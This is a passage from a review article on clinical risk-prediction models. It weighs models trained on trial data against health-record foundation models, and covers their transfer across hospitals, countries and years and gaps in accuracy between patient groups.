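Supporters of record-based models can reply that four trials are only four settings, while Cosmos covers 310 health systems. They can also cite Chekroud and colleagues, who suggest that the trial-based models might have done better with data on social circumstances, the course of symptoms over time, or simply more participants. Health records do contain years of history, though seldom regular symptom scores. Chekroud and colleagues also offer an explanation that would apply to record-based models. Trials may differ in how they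 recruit and treat patients, and because these conditions are the same for everyone in a trial, a model trained on that trial cannot learn how much they matter. Training on many hospitals solves this problem only if the model can infer from the records which practices applied to each patient.

Trial-based models don't always fail in this way. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, trained models on two other schizophrenia trials, one with 594 people who had been ill for some time and one with 323 in their first episode. When each model was tested on the other trial, they predicted remission at three months with balanced accuracies of 63.5% and 65.7%. The test was demanding because 30.5% of patients remitted in one trial and 67.8% in the other.

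The difference between the two studies may be partly due to how much patients' symptoms varied at entry. The standard deviation of initial symptom scores was 9 to 14 points in Chekroud's five trials and 18 to 20 in these two. If patients all start out about equally ill, initial severity does little to help a model predict their outcomes. That would slightly favour broader entry rules. But Coutts and colleagues also had cognitive test results and a longer follow-up, and either could explain the better scores.

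Their models were also much better at predicting how ill patients would be than how much they would improve. In the other trial, predicted and actual severity correlated at 0.4 or more. For the percentage change in symptoms, the correlation was 0.2 or less, so the predictions accounted for at most 4% of the variation between patients.

### TRisk and the refitted MAGGIC score

A much larger study of heart failure seems at first to offer the missing comparison. Shishir Rao and Kazem Rahimi doubt that a model can recover treatment effects from records alone, but they are more optimistic about prediction. *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* (Rao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRisk, a transformer trained on the records of English family practices and hospitals. The data covered 403,534 people with heart failure, whose median age was 79. The team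 trained the model on patients from 1,063 practices and tested it on 99,382 patients from 355 others, taking deaths from national records. TRisk isn't strictly a foundation model, because the team trained it separately for each outcome, but it processes a patient's history in much the same way as one.

TRisk had a C-index of 0.845 for death within three years, while the comparison model, MAGGIC-EHR, had 0.728. If both models flagged everyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%, TRisk would wrongly flag 17,178 test patients, compared with 24,871 for MAGGIC-EHR, and would miss 7,387 deaths, compared with 9,770.

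Rao and colleagues compared TRisk with a new version of MAGGIC, an established risk score for heart failure, which they fitted to the same English patients used to train TRisk. The new version had much the same inputs as the original, which came from 39,372 patients in 30 studies, a mixture of trials and observational cohorts. Because both models learned from the same population, the breadth of the data cannot explain the gap of 0.117 between them, and the comparison does not test data from records against data from trials.

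The difference comes from the type of model and its inputs. MAGGIC-EHR uses 13 characteristics, such as age, blood pressure and diabetes. The original score also relies on the ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, which the English data did not contain. The researchers substituted a rough category, which was "unknown" for 74% of patients. A standard grade of how far symptoms limit daily activity was missing for 96.6%, so they estimated it statistically.

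Other models in the study suggest why TRisk outperformed MAGGIC-EHR. MAGGIC-EHR+, which has six more inputs, including blood sodium and previous strokes, performed about as well as MAGGIC-EHR. A random survival forest, an ensemble of decision trees, was given the same 4,124 diagnosis, medicine and procedure codes as TRisk, each marked only as present or absent. It scored 0.754, so giving a flexible model thousands of codes instead of 13 characteristics closed about a fifth of the gap between MAGGIC-EHR and TRisk. TRisk also had the order of the entries and the patient's age at each one, and most of its advantage seems to come from that information and from a design that can use it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions of the design and the data are hard to separate.

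They also argue that their version of MAGGIC is a fair comparator because earlier tests of the original score gave a similar C-index of about 0.73. This is reasonable but not decisive, since a C-index depends on the patients tested. Ranking patients by risk is easier in a group that mixes fairly healthy people with the dying than in a group of similar patients.

The way the researchers chose the starting day for each prediction may have created such a mixture. They picked a random day between a patient's diagnosis and the end of follow-up, which for many patients was the day they died. Suppose one patient dies a year after diagnosis and another after ten years. The starting day always falls within three years of death for the first patient and does so 30% of the time for the second, so the average chance is 65%. If a clinic saw both patients every month, only 36% of the visits would be that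 close to death (1 year of the first patient's visits and 3 of the second's, out of 11 in total). The study therefore probably included a larger share of people near the end of life than a clinic sees on an ordinary day. A full record can make such people easy to recognise. The two entries that raised TRisk's predictions most were cardiac arrest and cancer that had spread to the lungs, and MAGGIC-EHR has no input for either.

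TRisk's scores varied less between groups of patients than those of the simpler models. The figures in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality in heart failure* (2025).

| Test patients | Number | MAGGIC-EHR | MAGGIC-EHR+ | TRisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 53,938 | 0.741 | 0.747 | 0.849 |
| Women | 45,444 | 0.712 | 0.719 | 0.841 |
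| Under 60 | 15,738 | 0.724 | 0.733 | 0.845 |
| 60 or over | 83,644 | 0.729 | 0.735 | 0.844 |
| Reduced ejection fraction | 21,468 | 0.681 | 0.690 | 0.799 |
| Preserved ejection fraction | 4,350 | 0.662 | 0.674 | 0.818 |

The gap between men and women shrank from 0.029 to 0.008. Rao and colleagues take such results as a sign of less biased modelling. Since all three models were trained on the same patients, broader data cannot explain the improvement. The table covers only ranking, not calibration, and it doesn't divide patients by ethnicity or income, or separate the very old from people in their sixties.

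The researchers then applied TRisk to 21,767 heart failure patients at a Boston hospital. After fine-tuning on 8,707 of them, it scored 0.802 on the rest. Without fine-tuning, it scored about 0.04 lower, and its predicted three-year risks were off by about 17 percentage points on average, compared with 5 after fine-tuning. The researchers did not test MAGGIC-EHR in Boston.

A third version, which learned only from the 8,707 Boston patients, did no better than guessing. Few trials enrol that many people. A transformer trained from scratch on a typical trial would probably fail for lack of data, whatever the trial's entry rules. If it did, comparing it with TRisk would not measure the harm done by narrow cohorts.

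### A trial-based model in a cancer clinic

The closest thing to a direct test is a study of prostate cancer. In *Assessment of a Clinical Trial–Derived Survival Model*, Coquet, Bievre and colleagues (2021) started from the winning entry in a public competition to predict survival in men whose cancer had spread and no longer responded to hormone treatment. They trained one model of that kind on 1,600 participants from three trials, and others on the records of patients at Stanford's cancer centre, where they had identified 513 men with the disease. They tested all the models on Stanford patients.

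In the trials, 24% of the men were 75 or older, compared with 37% at Stanford. The trial participants also had fewer other illnesses, and 99% of them were receiving the chemotherapy drug docetaxel, compared with 10% at Stanford.

| Model | Training patients | Inputs | Score at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-based | 1,600 | 101, of which 17 had to be estimated | 0.722 |
| Record-based, all available inputs | About 460 | 84 | 0.762 |
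| Record-based, best selection | About 460 | 25 | 0.792 |

Each score is the AUROC averaged over several periods after diagnosis. The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because the researchers chose the 25 inputs after trying several selections, which tends to inflate the score of the best one. The record-based model scored 0.04 higher with less than a third as many training patients. This is some evidence that the choice of patients matters, though the scores varied by about 0.1 from one subset of patients to the next.

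The trial-based model had two disadvantages unrelated to the narrowness of the trials. Three of its ten most important inputs were missing from the hospital's data, including a measure of how well patients managed daily life. The competing model was also trained on data from men at the same hospital, where doctors ordered the same tests and wrote the same kinds of entries. Errors shared by its training and test data could also have improved the competing model's results. When the researchers checked 30 of the Stanford patients by hand, the diagnosis was right for only 83%.

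Coquet and colleagues also set aside a tenth of the Stanford patients for a final test. On these patients, the best record-based model scored 0.596 and the trial-based model scored 0.398, which is worse than guessing. Neither figure deserves much weight because the test included only about 51 patients. The trial-based model had scored 0.722 on the other nine-tenths, who were also not in its training data.

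This result favours training on patients like those the model will serve. It does not clearly support training on broad data, because the winning model learned from a narrow sample of a few hundred men at one hospital. A national model tested at a hospital outside its training data would lack the advantage of training on similar patients.

The result also counts less against trials than the schizophrenia study does. The competition's winner had scored 0.768 in a fourth trial, so a model of that type lost about 0.05 when moved to an ordinary hospital, even with 17 inputs missing. Death from advanced cancer may simply be easier to predict than remission from psychosis.

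### A record-based score inside a trial

Researchers have also tested models built from routine records on trial participants. One of these, ROPRO, predicts cancer patients' survival from 27 characteristics. Its developers derived the formula from Flatiron Health's records of more than 125,000 Americans. Loureiro, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prognostic Scores in Oncology*, compared ROPRO with more complex models, including neural networks and random survival forests, which they trained on the records of about 122,000 Flatiron patients. They then tested all the models on 1,187 participants in OAK, a trial of an immunotherapy for lung cancer.

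On other Flatiron patients, ROPRO had a C-index of 0.701 and the best complex models had 0.720 to 0.723. That lead was no longer apparent in the trial, and raising the number of inputs from 27 to 44 or 88 did not help. Loureiro and colleagues conclude that the complex models' advantage did not generalise. The models may have learned record-keeping patterns that did not apply in the trial, or learned to tell deadlier cancers from milder ones, which does not help when every patient has the same disease.

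The trial may also have been too small to show the difference. With 15,075 Flatiron patients in the test, the 95% confidence interval around each score was about ±0.005. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so for 1,187 patients it would be about ±0.018, nearly as large as the lead.

Patients should be harder for any model to rank in a trial like OAK than in a general database, because the trial has fewer frail people and therefore fewer pairs of patients that are easy to rank. On a standard scale of daily functioning, where 0 means fully active, the standard deviation was 0.49 among the trial's participants and 0.80 among the Flatiron patients. A lower score in a trial therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a record-based model has become worse, and a trial-based model may score well in a clinic because the patients there vary more.

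The Royal Marsden Hospital score is a simple score that helps doctors select patients for cancer trials. It is also useful for predicting survival in ordinary care, according to the meta-analysis *Prognostic Significance of the Royal Marsden Hospital (RMH) Score* (2024). A score developed on ordinary patients might still predict their survival better.

### What a fair comparison would require

A cleaner experiment would train two types of model on each of two data sources and test all four models on the same patients. The C-indices in this table are invented.

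| | 5,000 trial participants | 5,000 patients from records |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Flexible model | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Comparing results across each row shows the effect of the data, which is 0.02 for the formula and 0.06 for the flexible model. Comparing down each column shows the effect of the model. In this table, the flexible model does better than the formula only when the data are broad, as one would expect if flexible models predict poorly for patients unlike those they were trained on. The heart failure study has far more patients but provides results for only the right-hand column of such a table, and the prostate cancer study provides results for only the top row.

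All four models would need the same inputs, so any measurement missing from one source would have to be dropped. The test patients should come from hospitals that contributed to neither source, so that no model has the Stanford model's advantage of being tested where it was trained. Their outcomes should come from an independent record, such as a death register. To detect differences of 0.02, the test set should have roughly as many patients as the Flatiron study's 15,000, rather than the trial's 1,187.

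A third column could show results for models trained on 5,000 patients from the records who met the trials' entry rules, which would make the comparison easier to interpret. If these models did as well as those trained on all kinds of patients, the entry rules would do little harm, and any remaining difference from the trial column would come from something else, such as who consents to take part or how carefully trial staff measure things.

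Supporters of broad data expect record-based models to improve most on trial-based models for people whom trials exclude. Researchers should therefore report results separately for test patients who would and would not have qualified for the trials, and check both calibration and ranking in each group. If the gains are just as large among patients who would have qualified, better coverage of excluded groups is unlikely to explain them.

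This design would need to change for a foundation model, because 5,000 patients are too few to pretrain one. Researchers could instead take a model already pretrained on records and fine-tune one copy on the trial participants and another on the same number of ordinary patients. Equal scores on the test patients would suggest that broad pretraining makes up for a narrow fine-tuning sample. If the copy fine-tuned on trial participants did worse, that would suggest that the choice of patients for fine-tuning matters even after broad pretraining.

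Trial data are hard to obtain, but researchers can overcome this. The Yale archive that supplied the schizophrenia trials holds data from more than 246 trials, and the original MAGGIC score shows that researchers can pool tens of thousands of heart failure patients from separate studies. After comparing samples of equal size, they could increase the number of record patients to 50,000 and then to millions, which no trial can match. If the record-based model performed better only with these larger samples, its advantage would come from the quantity of data. A hospital choosing between the two models might not care about the reason, but it would matter to anyone deciding whether to loosen trial entry rules, since looser rules would make trial patients more varied without adding anywhere near a million of them.

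## Whether accuracy carries over to other hospitals, countries and years

Developers usually test a model on new patients from the hospitals or insurers that supplied its training data. Testing it at an unfamiliar hospital, in another country or on records from a later year is a better way to find out whether its accuracy still depends on the practices of particular clinics, despite its broad training data.

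### ReClaim outside its claims database

Ma and colleagues ran one of the widest sets of such tests. They trained ReClaim on the claims of 118 million Americans up to the end of 2022 and held back another million people from the same database for testing. For each of more than 1,000 diseases, they measured how well the model predicted who would get a first diagnosis at least a year later. They then repeated the test on two sets of hospital records. One was EHRSHOT, a public Stanford dataset with 5,845 usable patients. The other covered 113,590 patients of Yale New Haven Health, which runs five hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island.

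The researchers compared ReClaim with LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and Delphi, the transformer first built on UK Biobank data. They trained a separate LightGBM model for each disease. The table shows the average AUROC across diseases as a percentage, with patients compared only to others of the same sex and ten-year age group.

| Test patients | ReClaim | Delphi | LightGBM | ReClaim's lead over Delphi | Diseases on which ReClaim beat Delphi |
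|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out claims, to 2022 | 75.6% | 69.4% | 66.3% | 6.2 points | 92% |
| Held-out claims, 2023 onward | 67.9% | 63.0% | 50.4% | 4.9 points | 77% |
| Stanford records | 72.6% | 69.0% | 64.7% | 3.6 points | 73% |
| Yale records | 69.7% | 67.7% | 63.8% | 2.0 points | 63% |

ReClaim was the most accurate model everywhere, but at Yale its lead over Delphi shrank by two-thirds. Its accuracy also fell the most there, by 5.9 points, compared with 2.5 for LightGBM and 1.7 for Delphi. One likely reason is that ReClaim uses more kinds of information, some of which hospital records lack. Claims list what each service cost and hospital records do not, so the researchers had to mark every cost as missing. Delphi uses only diagnoses and basic demographic facts, which both sources contain.

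Ma and colleagues point to differences in coding and in how common the diseases were. People enter hospital records because they are ill, and the average disease was about three times as common in the Stanford data as in the claims, and one and a half times as common at Yale. But frequency alone can't explain the losses, because ReClaim did better at Stanford than at Yale even though Stanford differed more from the claims. A difference of that size matters more for calibration than for ranking. The test ranked patients by a raw score instead of a probability, so it doesn't show whether ReClaim's risk estimates would be accurate at either place.

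The table can show only a limited amount about broad data, also because all three models were trained on the same population. The researchers retrained Delphi on the whole claims database and trained LightGBM on 5 million people from it. ReClaim's lead must therefore come from something other than a broader population. ReClaim has 1.7 billion parameters, while the published Delphi has 2.2 million. ReClaim also uses medicines, procedures and costs. LightGBM used counts of each code, without the order in which the codes occurred.

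ReClaim's second stage of training raised its score the most. After general pretraining on data from 118 million people, it scored 61.8%, below both rivals. Enlarging it from 140 million to 1.7 billion parameters had added only 1.3 points. It overtook both rivals after the researchers trained it on 100,000 histories rewritten so that only new diagnoses were left to predict. Delphi needed such a stage less because it already predicts little besides diagnoses.

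The best argument for ReClaim's scale is its performance on 437 rare diseases, each affecting at most 5 people in 10,000. On held-out claims it beat LightGBM by 16.9 points and Delphi by 7.1, more than its average lead. A single hospital has too few cases of such diseases to train or test a model on. In a group of 5,845 people, a disease that affects 5 in 10,000 would have about three cases, or about nine if it were three times as common. The Stanford average is informative because it covers 1,024 diseases, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on any particular rare one.

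Some of the errors come from how the test defines a healthy person. In the prediabetes test, a patient who already has a code for type 2 diabetes but none for prediabetes counts as free of prediabetes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such scores measure how well a model predicts codes, not disease.

### Later years

ReClaim seems to have lost more accuracy when tested on later years than when tested at different hospitals. Its score fell by almost eight points when it had only histories from before 2023 to predict diagnoses from 2023 onward. But LightGBM, which had scored about 64% at two unfamiliar health systems, fell to 50.4% on this test, no better than guessing. Something besides the passage of time probably made the test harder, because American medicine did not change enough in two years to make every old pattern useless.

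One possible reason for the drop is a longer gap between prediction and diagnosis. On the earlier claims, ReClaim scored 81.0% for diagnoses a month ahead, 75.6% for a year and 61.1% for five years. If the later test involved longer gaps, they would explain part of the drop, separately from any changes in care. ReClaim's forecasts of patients' next-year costs explained 37% of the variation in the earlier period and 45% in the later one, but their average error rose from about $5,000 to $7,300 per person.

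Earlier work with smaller models gave some reason to think that pretraining slows the loss of accuracy over time. On Stanford's records, the AUROC of a foundation model fell by about 3% in later years, compared with 7% for a conventional model. These figures come from one health system and from models much smaller than current ones, so they may not hold for other hospitals or newer models.

A change in local practice can suddenly make a model less accurate. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Its model, a small neural network with 91 inputs, predicted death in hospital within two weeks. When one hospital cut back on two blood tests, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. When two other hospitals replaced a test for heart damage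 with a more sensitive version, the researchers detected no shift. This fits the evidence that models learn from doctors' decisions to order tests as well as from the results.

### A British model in Denmark

Shmatko and colleagues applied the original Delphi, trained on 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers, to 1.93 million Danes without changing its parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.67 in Denmark, compared with 0.69 for later diagnoses among the UK volunteers. (The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.76, but that is for predicting the next entry in a record, which may come only weeks later, when doctors are already investigating.) Delphi predicted mostly the same diseases well in both countries, with a correlation of 0.76.

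A loss of 0.02 is small for a move between countries, and Delphi is a tiny model trained on an unrepresentative sample of healthy, fairly affluent volunteers. This counts against the view that good transfer requires broad data. However, the researchers made the two populations alike, which may have helped. They chose Danes aged 50 to 80, close to the volunteers' ages, kept only each person's first diagnosis of a disease, and removed any code that UK Biobank lacked. Britain and Denmark also both have public health services. The test was harder in one respect, because the Danish registers had no information on weight, smoking or drinking.

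Delphi's accuracy was also modest to begin with. When Shmatko and colleagues simulated the volunteers' futures from age 60, about 17% of the diagnoses simulated for the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for guesses based on age and sex. Delphi matched standard risk scores for heart disease and dementia, but for diabetes it did worse than HbA1c, a single blood measure that reflects average blood sugar over recent months.

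Delphi's small loss of accuracy in Denmark may be partly due to a pattern it learned in Britain that could not apply there. It had learned to tell which British volunteers had hospital records in the data, and it predicted far higher rates of septicaemia and similar diseases for them. The Danish diagnoses all came from hospital and death registers, so this pattern could not separate people with linked records from people without. Delphi also learned death rates that are too low between the ages of about 40 and 70, when most of the British volunteers were recruited, because they had to be alive to join and the data therefore contain no deaths before they joined. A ranking score like the AUROC can stay high even when the predicted rates are too low.

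### When two countries use different codes

A model can transfer to a new hospital only if it can interpret that hospital's codes. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a model called EHR-FM on more than 3 million patients from Taiwan's national health insurance and 2 million from several American states. Paracetamol could have a single code in the American data and hundreds of billing codes in Taiwan's. Without translation, the model would have learned about each of those billing codes separately, as if they were unrelated medicines.

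Before training, the researchers converted the codes in the records to one standard set, using official conversion tables where these existed. For the rest, they used a language model to find the closest standard code and kept the result if the model's output gave a confidence of medium or higher. They then tried to match the remaining codes by the wording of their descriptions, and left any that still had no match unchanged.

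The largest EHR-FM predicted 11 chronic diseases with an average AUROC of 92.2% in American patients and 95.0% in Taiwanese patients, compared with 85.8% and 93.4% for LightGBM. These test patients came from the same databases as the training patients, so the scores don't show whether accuracy carries over to other databases. A harder test used six diagnoses in EHRSHOT, where more than 20% of the codes did not match EHR-FM's before translation. For each disease, the researchers gave the model examples of between 1 and 128 Stanford patients who had it and an equal number who didn't. EHR-FM did better than CLMBR, a model that Stanford had pretrained on 2.57 million of its own patients. Even a version of EHR-FM about the same size as CLMBR did better in nearly every comparison.

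An outside model therefore beat one trained on the hospital's own records, which is some of the best evidence that broad pretraining transfers. The evidence isn't decisive, because EHR-FM had a newer design and was trained on about twice as many patients as CLMBR. The code translation also contributed to the result by an unknown amount. To get the same result, another hospital would have to translate its own codes first, and a wrong translation could record one illness as another without any warning.

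### Comet and Curiosity on familiar ground

Epic's models have the broadest American data, but their developers have not yet published a test at a health system outside the training data. Waxler and colleagues randomly assigned 90% of patients to training and 10% to testing, so the test patients had seen the same doctors in the same years as the training patients. They left tests on later periods to future work. Nagarathnam and colleagues split patients the same way for the second version. The scores of both versions measure how well they predict for new patients inside Cosmos and are not external validation.

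Within Cosmos, the second version is mostly a little better than the first. Its AUROC for adults' readmission within 30 days was 0.799, compared with 0.772 for the first version and 0.719 for a model trained only on that task. Its average error in predicting the length of a hospital stay was 2.77 days, down from 2.85. Its errors for four laboratory values, including cholesterol, were 18% to 46% smaller. Its AUROC for adults' risk of death within 30 days was 0.94 after admission to hospital and 0.82 after entering a hospice, where nearly everyone is close to death. Predictions of new disease barely changed, improving slightly for five of six diseases and worsening slightly for asthma.

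Models built for one task can still match or outperform a foundation model on some measures. Waxler and colleagues trained such models on up to 5 million of the same Cosmos patients and compared them with Comet. Comet had the higher AUROC on four of five tasks about flare-ups of a chronic illness, such as asthma attacks, but on only one of six tasks about new diseases. On all six of those, it had the higher area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to whether the patients with the highest predicted risks fall ill. Because all the models were trained on data from the same source, these comparisons measure what the foundation model adds but not the effect of training on a broader range of patients.

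Nagarathnam and colleagues say prospective studies are still needed in unfamiliar settings, ways of working and time periods, along with checks of calibration at each site. Before those studies are done, Epic could learn a good deal from its existing data by training a model on 280 of the 310 health systems and testing it on the other 30, after removing anyone who had been a patient in both groups. All 30 would still use Epic's software, so this would be an easier test than one at hospitals that use other software.

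### More data, more variety or a better design

A model may do well at a new hospital because it was trained on more records, because those records came from a wider variety of patients and hospitals, or because its design picks up more durable patterns. Most published tests change all three at once.

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, came closer than most to separating them. They used 122,251 intensive care stays from three American health systems: the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. At the University of Chicago, 55% of patients were African American, compared with 12% at Northwestern and 7% in Boston. Experts had already converted all three datasets to a common format. The researchers trained the same kinds of model at each health system, tested each model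 there and at the other two, and then trained the models again on all three datasets together. The models predicted 12 events after the first day of the stay, such as death or the need for a ventilator.

| Model | Tested at home | Tested at another system | Loss from moving | Gain from pooling all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 | 0.002 |
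| Transformer, longer training | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

LightGBM lost three times as much accuracy as the transformer when moved to another hospital. Both had learned from the same patients, which suggests that the difference came from the models' design, but the comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage. The transformer turned each stay into a numerical summary, and a simple regression predicted the outcome from that summary. The researchers appear to have fitted this regression on patients from the test hospital. If so, only the transferred transformer's predictions drew on local outcomes. In the ReClaim study, where neither kind of model used local outcomes, the large transformer lost more accuracy than LightGBM did.

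Pooling directly tested whether more varied training data helps, and it gave almost no benefit to hospitals that already had thousands of their own patients. Chicago's university hospital gained more than five times as many training patients, from two very different populations, and the transformer's AUROC there rose by 0.004. LightGBM's score fell by 0.003 at two of the three systems, too little to distinguish from chance. Intensive care may be unusual because its patients are watched closely and outcomes come soon, so a model of slow diseases seen in clinics might gain more from extra hospitals.

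Sun and colleagues tried to hold the amount of training constant by pretraining a small health-record foundation model in three ways, each on 6 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each version on data from American patients and tested it on other patients.

| Pretraining data | Average AUROC, American patients |
|---|---|
| None | 88.4% |
| 6 billion Taiwanese tokens | 89.8% |
| 100 million American tokens, repeated 60 times | 91.0% |
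| 100 million American tokens, repeated 30 times, and 3 billion Taiwanese tokens | 91.2% |

Sun and colleagues stress the last row of the table, where mixing data from the two countries did better than repeating American data, by 0.2 points on average. Predictions improved for ten of the 11 diseases, by about 0.4 points each, but worsened by 2.3 points for kidney cancer. More strikingly, the model did better on American patients after training repeatedly on a small sample of American records than after training on 60 times as much fresh data from Taiwan.

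Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the mixed data contained about 30 times as many different tokens as the American sample alone. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of patients equal by training one model on 100,000 patients from a single hospital and another on 1,000 patients from each of 100 hospitals. Both would then be tested on patients from other hospitals. None of these studies did that. In the closest comparison using trial data, schizophrenia models trained on four trials instead of one showed no benefit from variety, though with far fewer patients.

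### How an added hospital can make a model worse

Training on data from more hospitals can even make a model less accurate. Compton, Zhang and Puli (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding a second hospital's medical images often had this effect, even when the addition made the training data more like the test data. Each hospital's equipment left its own traces on the images, and the disease was more common at one hospital than at the other, so the model learned to connect the traces with the disease.

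Health records contain signs of where they came from, such as a local billing code or a test that only one laboratory runs. Suppose 5% of patients die at a local hospital and 20% die at a referral centre. The referral centre gives every patient a blood test that the local hospital never uses. A model trained on both hospitals' records will learn to associate the test with four times the risk of death, although the test has nothing to do with how ill a patient is.

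Within either hospital, this clue doesn't help predict who will die, because either every patient has had the test or none has. It appears predictive in the combined data because the referral centre has 80% of the deaths but only 46% of the survivors. A model using only whether each patient had the test would reach an AUROC of 0.67. This effect could account for part of the scores from a large pool such as Cosmos. Developers could check by calculating the AUROC within each hospital and averaging the results.

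The clue does no harm as long as it identifies the referral centre, where patients really are at higher risk. But if another local hospital, also with a death rate of 5%, starts to use the test, the model will predict a risk near 20% for that hospital's average patient. The clue can also reduce accuracy at the original hospitals, because a model that can lower its training penalty with an easy clue may learn less about the subtler signs that separate dying patients from recovering ones in the same hospital.

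Developers can sometimes break the link by balancing the data. If they keep all 500 deaths at the local hospital but only 2,000 of its 9,500 survivors, both hospitals have a death rate of 20% and the test no longer predicts death. But this discards 7,500 patients, and the model overstates risk at the local hospital until somebody rescales its predictions. Compton and colleagues found that balancing helped in some cases and not in others. It is harder with health records, because they may contain dozens of traces of a hospital, each linked to a different disease, and a sample balanced for one disease will be unbalanced for the next.

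Adding records from a new hospital can also make a model less accurate when they contain no misleading clue, because the hospital's patients are different. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), by Shen, Raji and Chen, describes a trade-off between having more data and having data that resemble the patients the model will serve. Whether the extra data help depends on how much a hospital already has. If a hospital's true risk of some complication is 10% and it has records of 500 patients, its own estimate will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points. Adding 9,500 patients from places where the risk is 13% moves the estimate to about 12.9%, which is off by 2.9 points. A hospital with only 50 patients would typically be off by 4.2 points on its own, so the same addition would improve its estimate.

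The Toronto study found both effects. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by about 0.04 at both teaching and community hospitals. But as the researchers fine-tuned the model on more patients from community hospitals, it became steadily less accurate at the teaching hospitals. The model performed best at one teaching hospital when the researchers left another teaching hospital out of the training data. The biggest difference between these two hospitals was their share of patients in a diagnostic group made up largely of people in palliative care, the group for which the model was least accurate. Subasri and colleagues conclude that the benefit of extra data depends on the type of hospital.

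### What local training repairs

A hospital that adopts an outside model can correct much of this with its own records. The simplest method is to rescale the predictions. If the model predicts an average risk of 4% but 8% of patients have the outcome, the hospital can roughly double the low risks and raise the high ones by less, so that none exceeds 100%. This corrects the average without changing how the model ranks patients.

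Fine-tuning can also change how a model ranks patients, because the model learns what local codes and habits mean. The heart failure model TRisk needed fine-tuning when it moved from England to Boston, where its risk estimates were otherwise far off. Burkhart and colleagues recount that researchers moved an early Stanford model to a children's hospital in Toronto and to Beth Israel in Boston, and continued its pretraining on local records. It quickly matched the best results from local training.

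In the intensive care study, a model trained at the other two systems usually beat a local one when the local hospital had few patients. The local model caught up after roughly 3,000 training examples, though the point varied between hospitals and measures. An outside model is therefore most useful to a small hospital or one that has just begun to keep electronic records. Hospitals can build a shared model without sharing records by each training a copy and averaging the parameters. In this study, such a model scored 0.01 to 0.02 below one trained on the pooled records, and on average no better than a local model trained on full data.

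Local training needs repeating as care changes, but too much of it can make the model worse. In Toronto, the best schedule updated the model about every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data. Longer training made the model lose older patterns that were still useful.

Fine-tuning also can't make up for illnesses missing from the hospital's own records. Rare diseases provide few cases to tune on, since a disease that affects 5 people in 10,000 will have one or two cases among 3,000 patients. A hospital would have to take ReClaim's advantage on such diseases largely on trust, or check it by combining its cases with those of many other hospitals.

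## Whether gaps between patient groups shrink

If broader data help neglected groups most, as supporters expect, the gaps in accuracy between groups should shrink. To check this, researchers must score the model separately for each group, and the answer can depend on which metric they choose.

### Equal rankings, unequal misses

Suppose a hospital follows up every patient with a predicted risk of 15% or more. It serves two groups of 1,000 people, and 150 people in each group will fall ill. The groups differ only in that group B's records contain less information, so the model predicts half the risk for people in group B that it predicts for the same kinds of people in group A.

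| People in each group | Number who fall ill | Predicted risk in A | Predicted risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 20% |
| 300 | 60 | 20% | 10% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 1% |

The AUROC is 0.80 in both groups because the order is the same. But the hospital follows up 500 people in group A and only 200 in group B, so it misses 10 of the 150 cases in A and 70 of the 150 in B.

In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) found a milder version of this in real patients. They used data from All of Us, an American research programme that links health records to surveys about access to care. Their regression model predicted who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. Its AUROC did not differ significantly by access to care, but at the chosen threshold it identified 66% of new cases among people with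 ordinary access, 58% among people who had trouble affording care and 57% among people who had delayed it. People with poor access also had more self-reported illnesses missing from their records, an average of 2.0 compared with 1.7.

The size of that gap is less certain than the paper's narrow confidence intervals suggest. Only about 310 of the 52,046 people (0.6%) developed diabetes. The study also counted only recorded diagnoses, so it missed undiagnosed cases.

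### Which measure fits which decision

The next table applies several common measures to the invented hospital.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | Ranking patients within one group |
| Share of cases found | 93% | 53% | Alerts and follow-up, where a missed case does the most harm |
| Share of healthy people flagged | 42% | 14% | Decisions where a false alarm leads to risky tests or treatment |
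| Average predicted risk (true risk 15%) | 15% | 7.5% | Weighing a patient's risk against a treatment's side effects |
| Share of people selected | 50% | 20% | Dividing a scarce service between groups with equal need |

Equalised odds, a widely used fairness standard, requires groups to match on both the share of cases found and the share of healthy people flagged. Demographic parity requires only that the same share of each group be selected, which makes little sense if one group is much sicker. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (2025) measures demographic parity as the lowest selection rate divided by the highest, so rates of 20% and 50% give 0.4. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) objects that equalised odds ignores group size, and instead uses an index of how far each group's error rate departs from the overall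 rate, combined across categories such as race or type of insurance.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, work out which errors matter most in particular hospital decisions. For readmission, they give priority to missed cases, because a patient the model fails to flag goes home without extra nursing visits, while a false alarm mainly wastes staff time. For sepsis, delay can kill, but too many alarms lead nurses to ignore them, so they compare missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms. For predictions of death in hospital, by contrast, a false alarm may prompt doctors to discuss the goals of care with a family too early.

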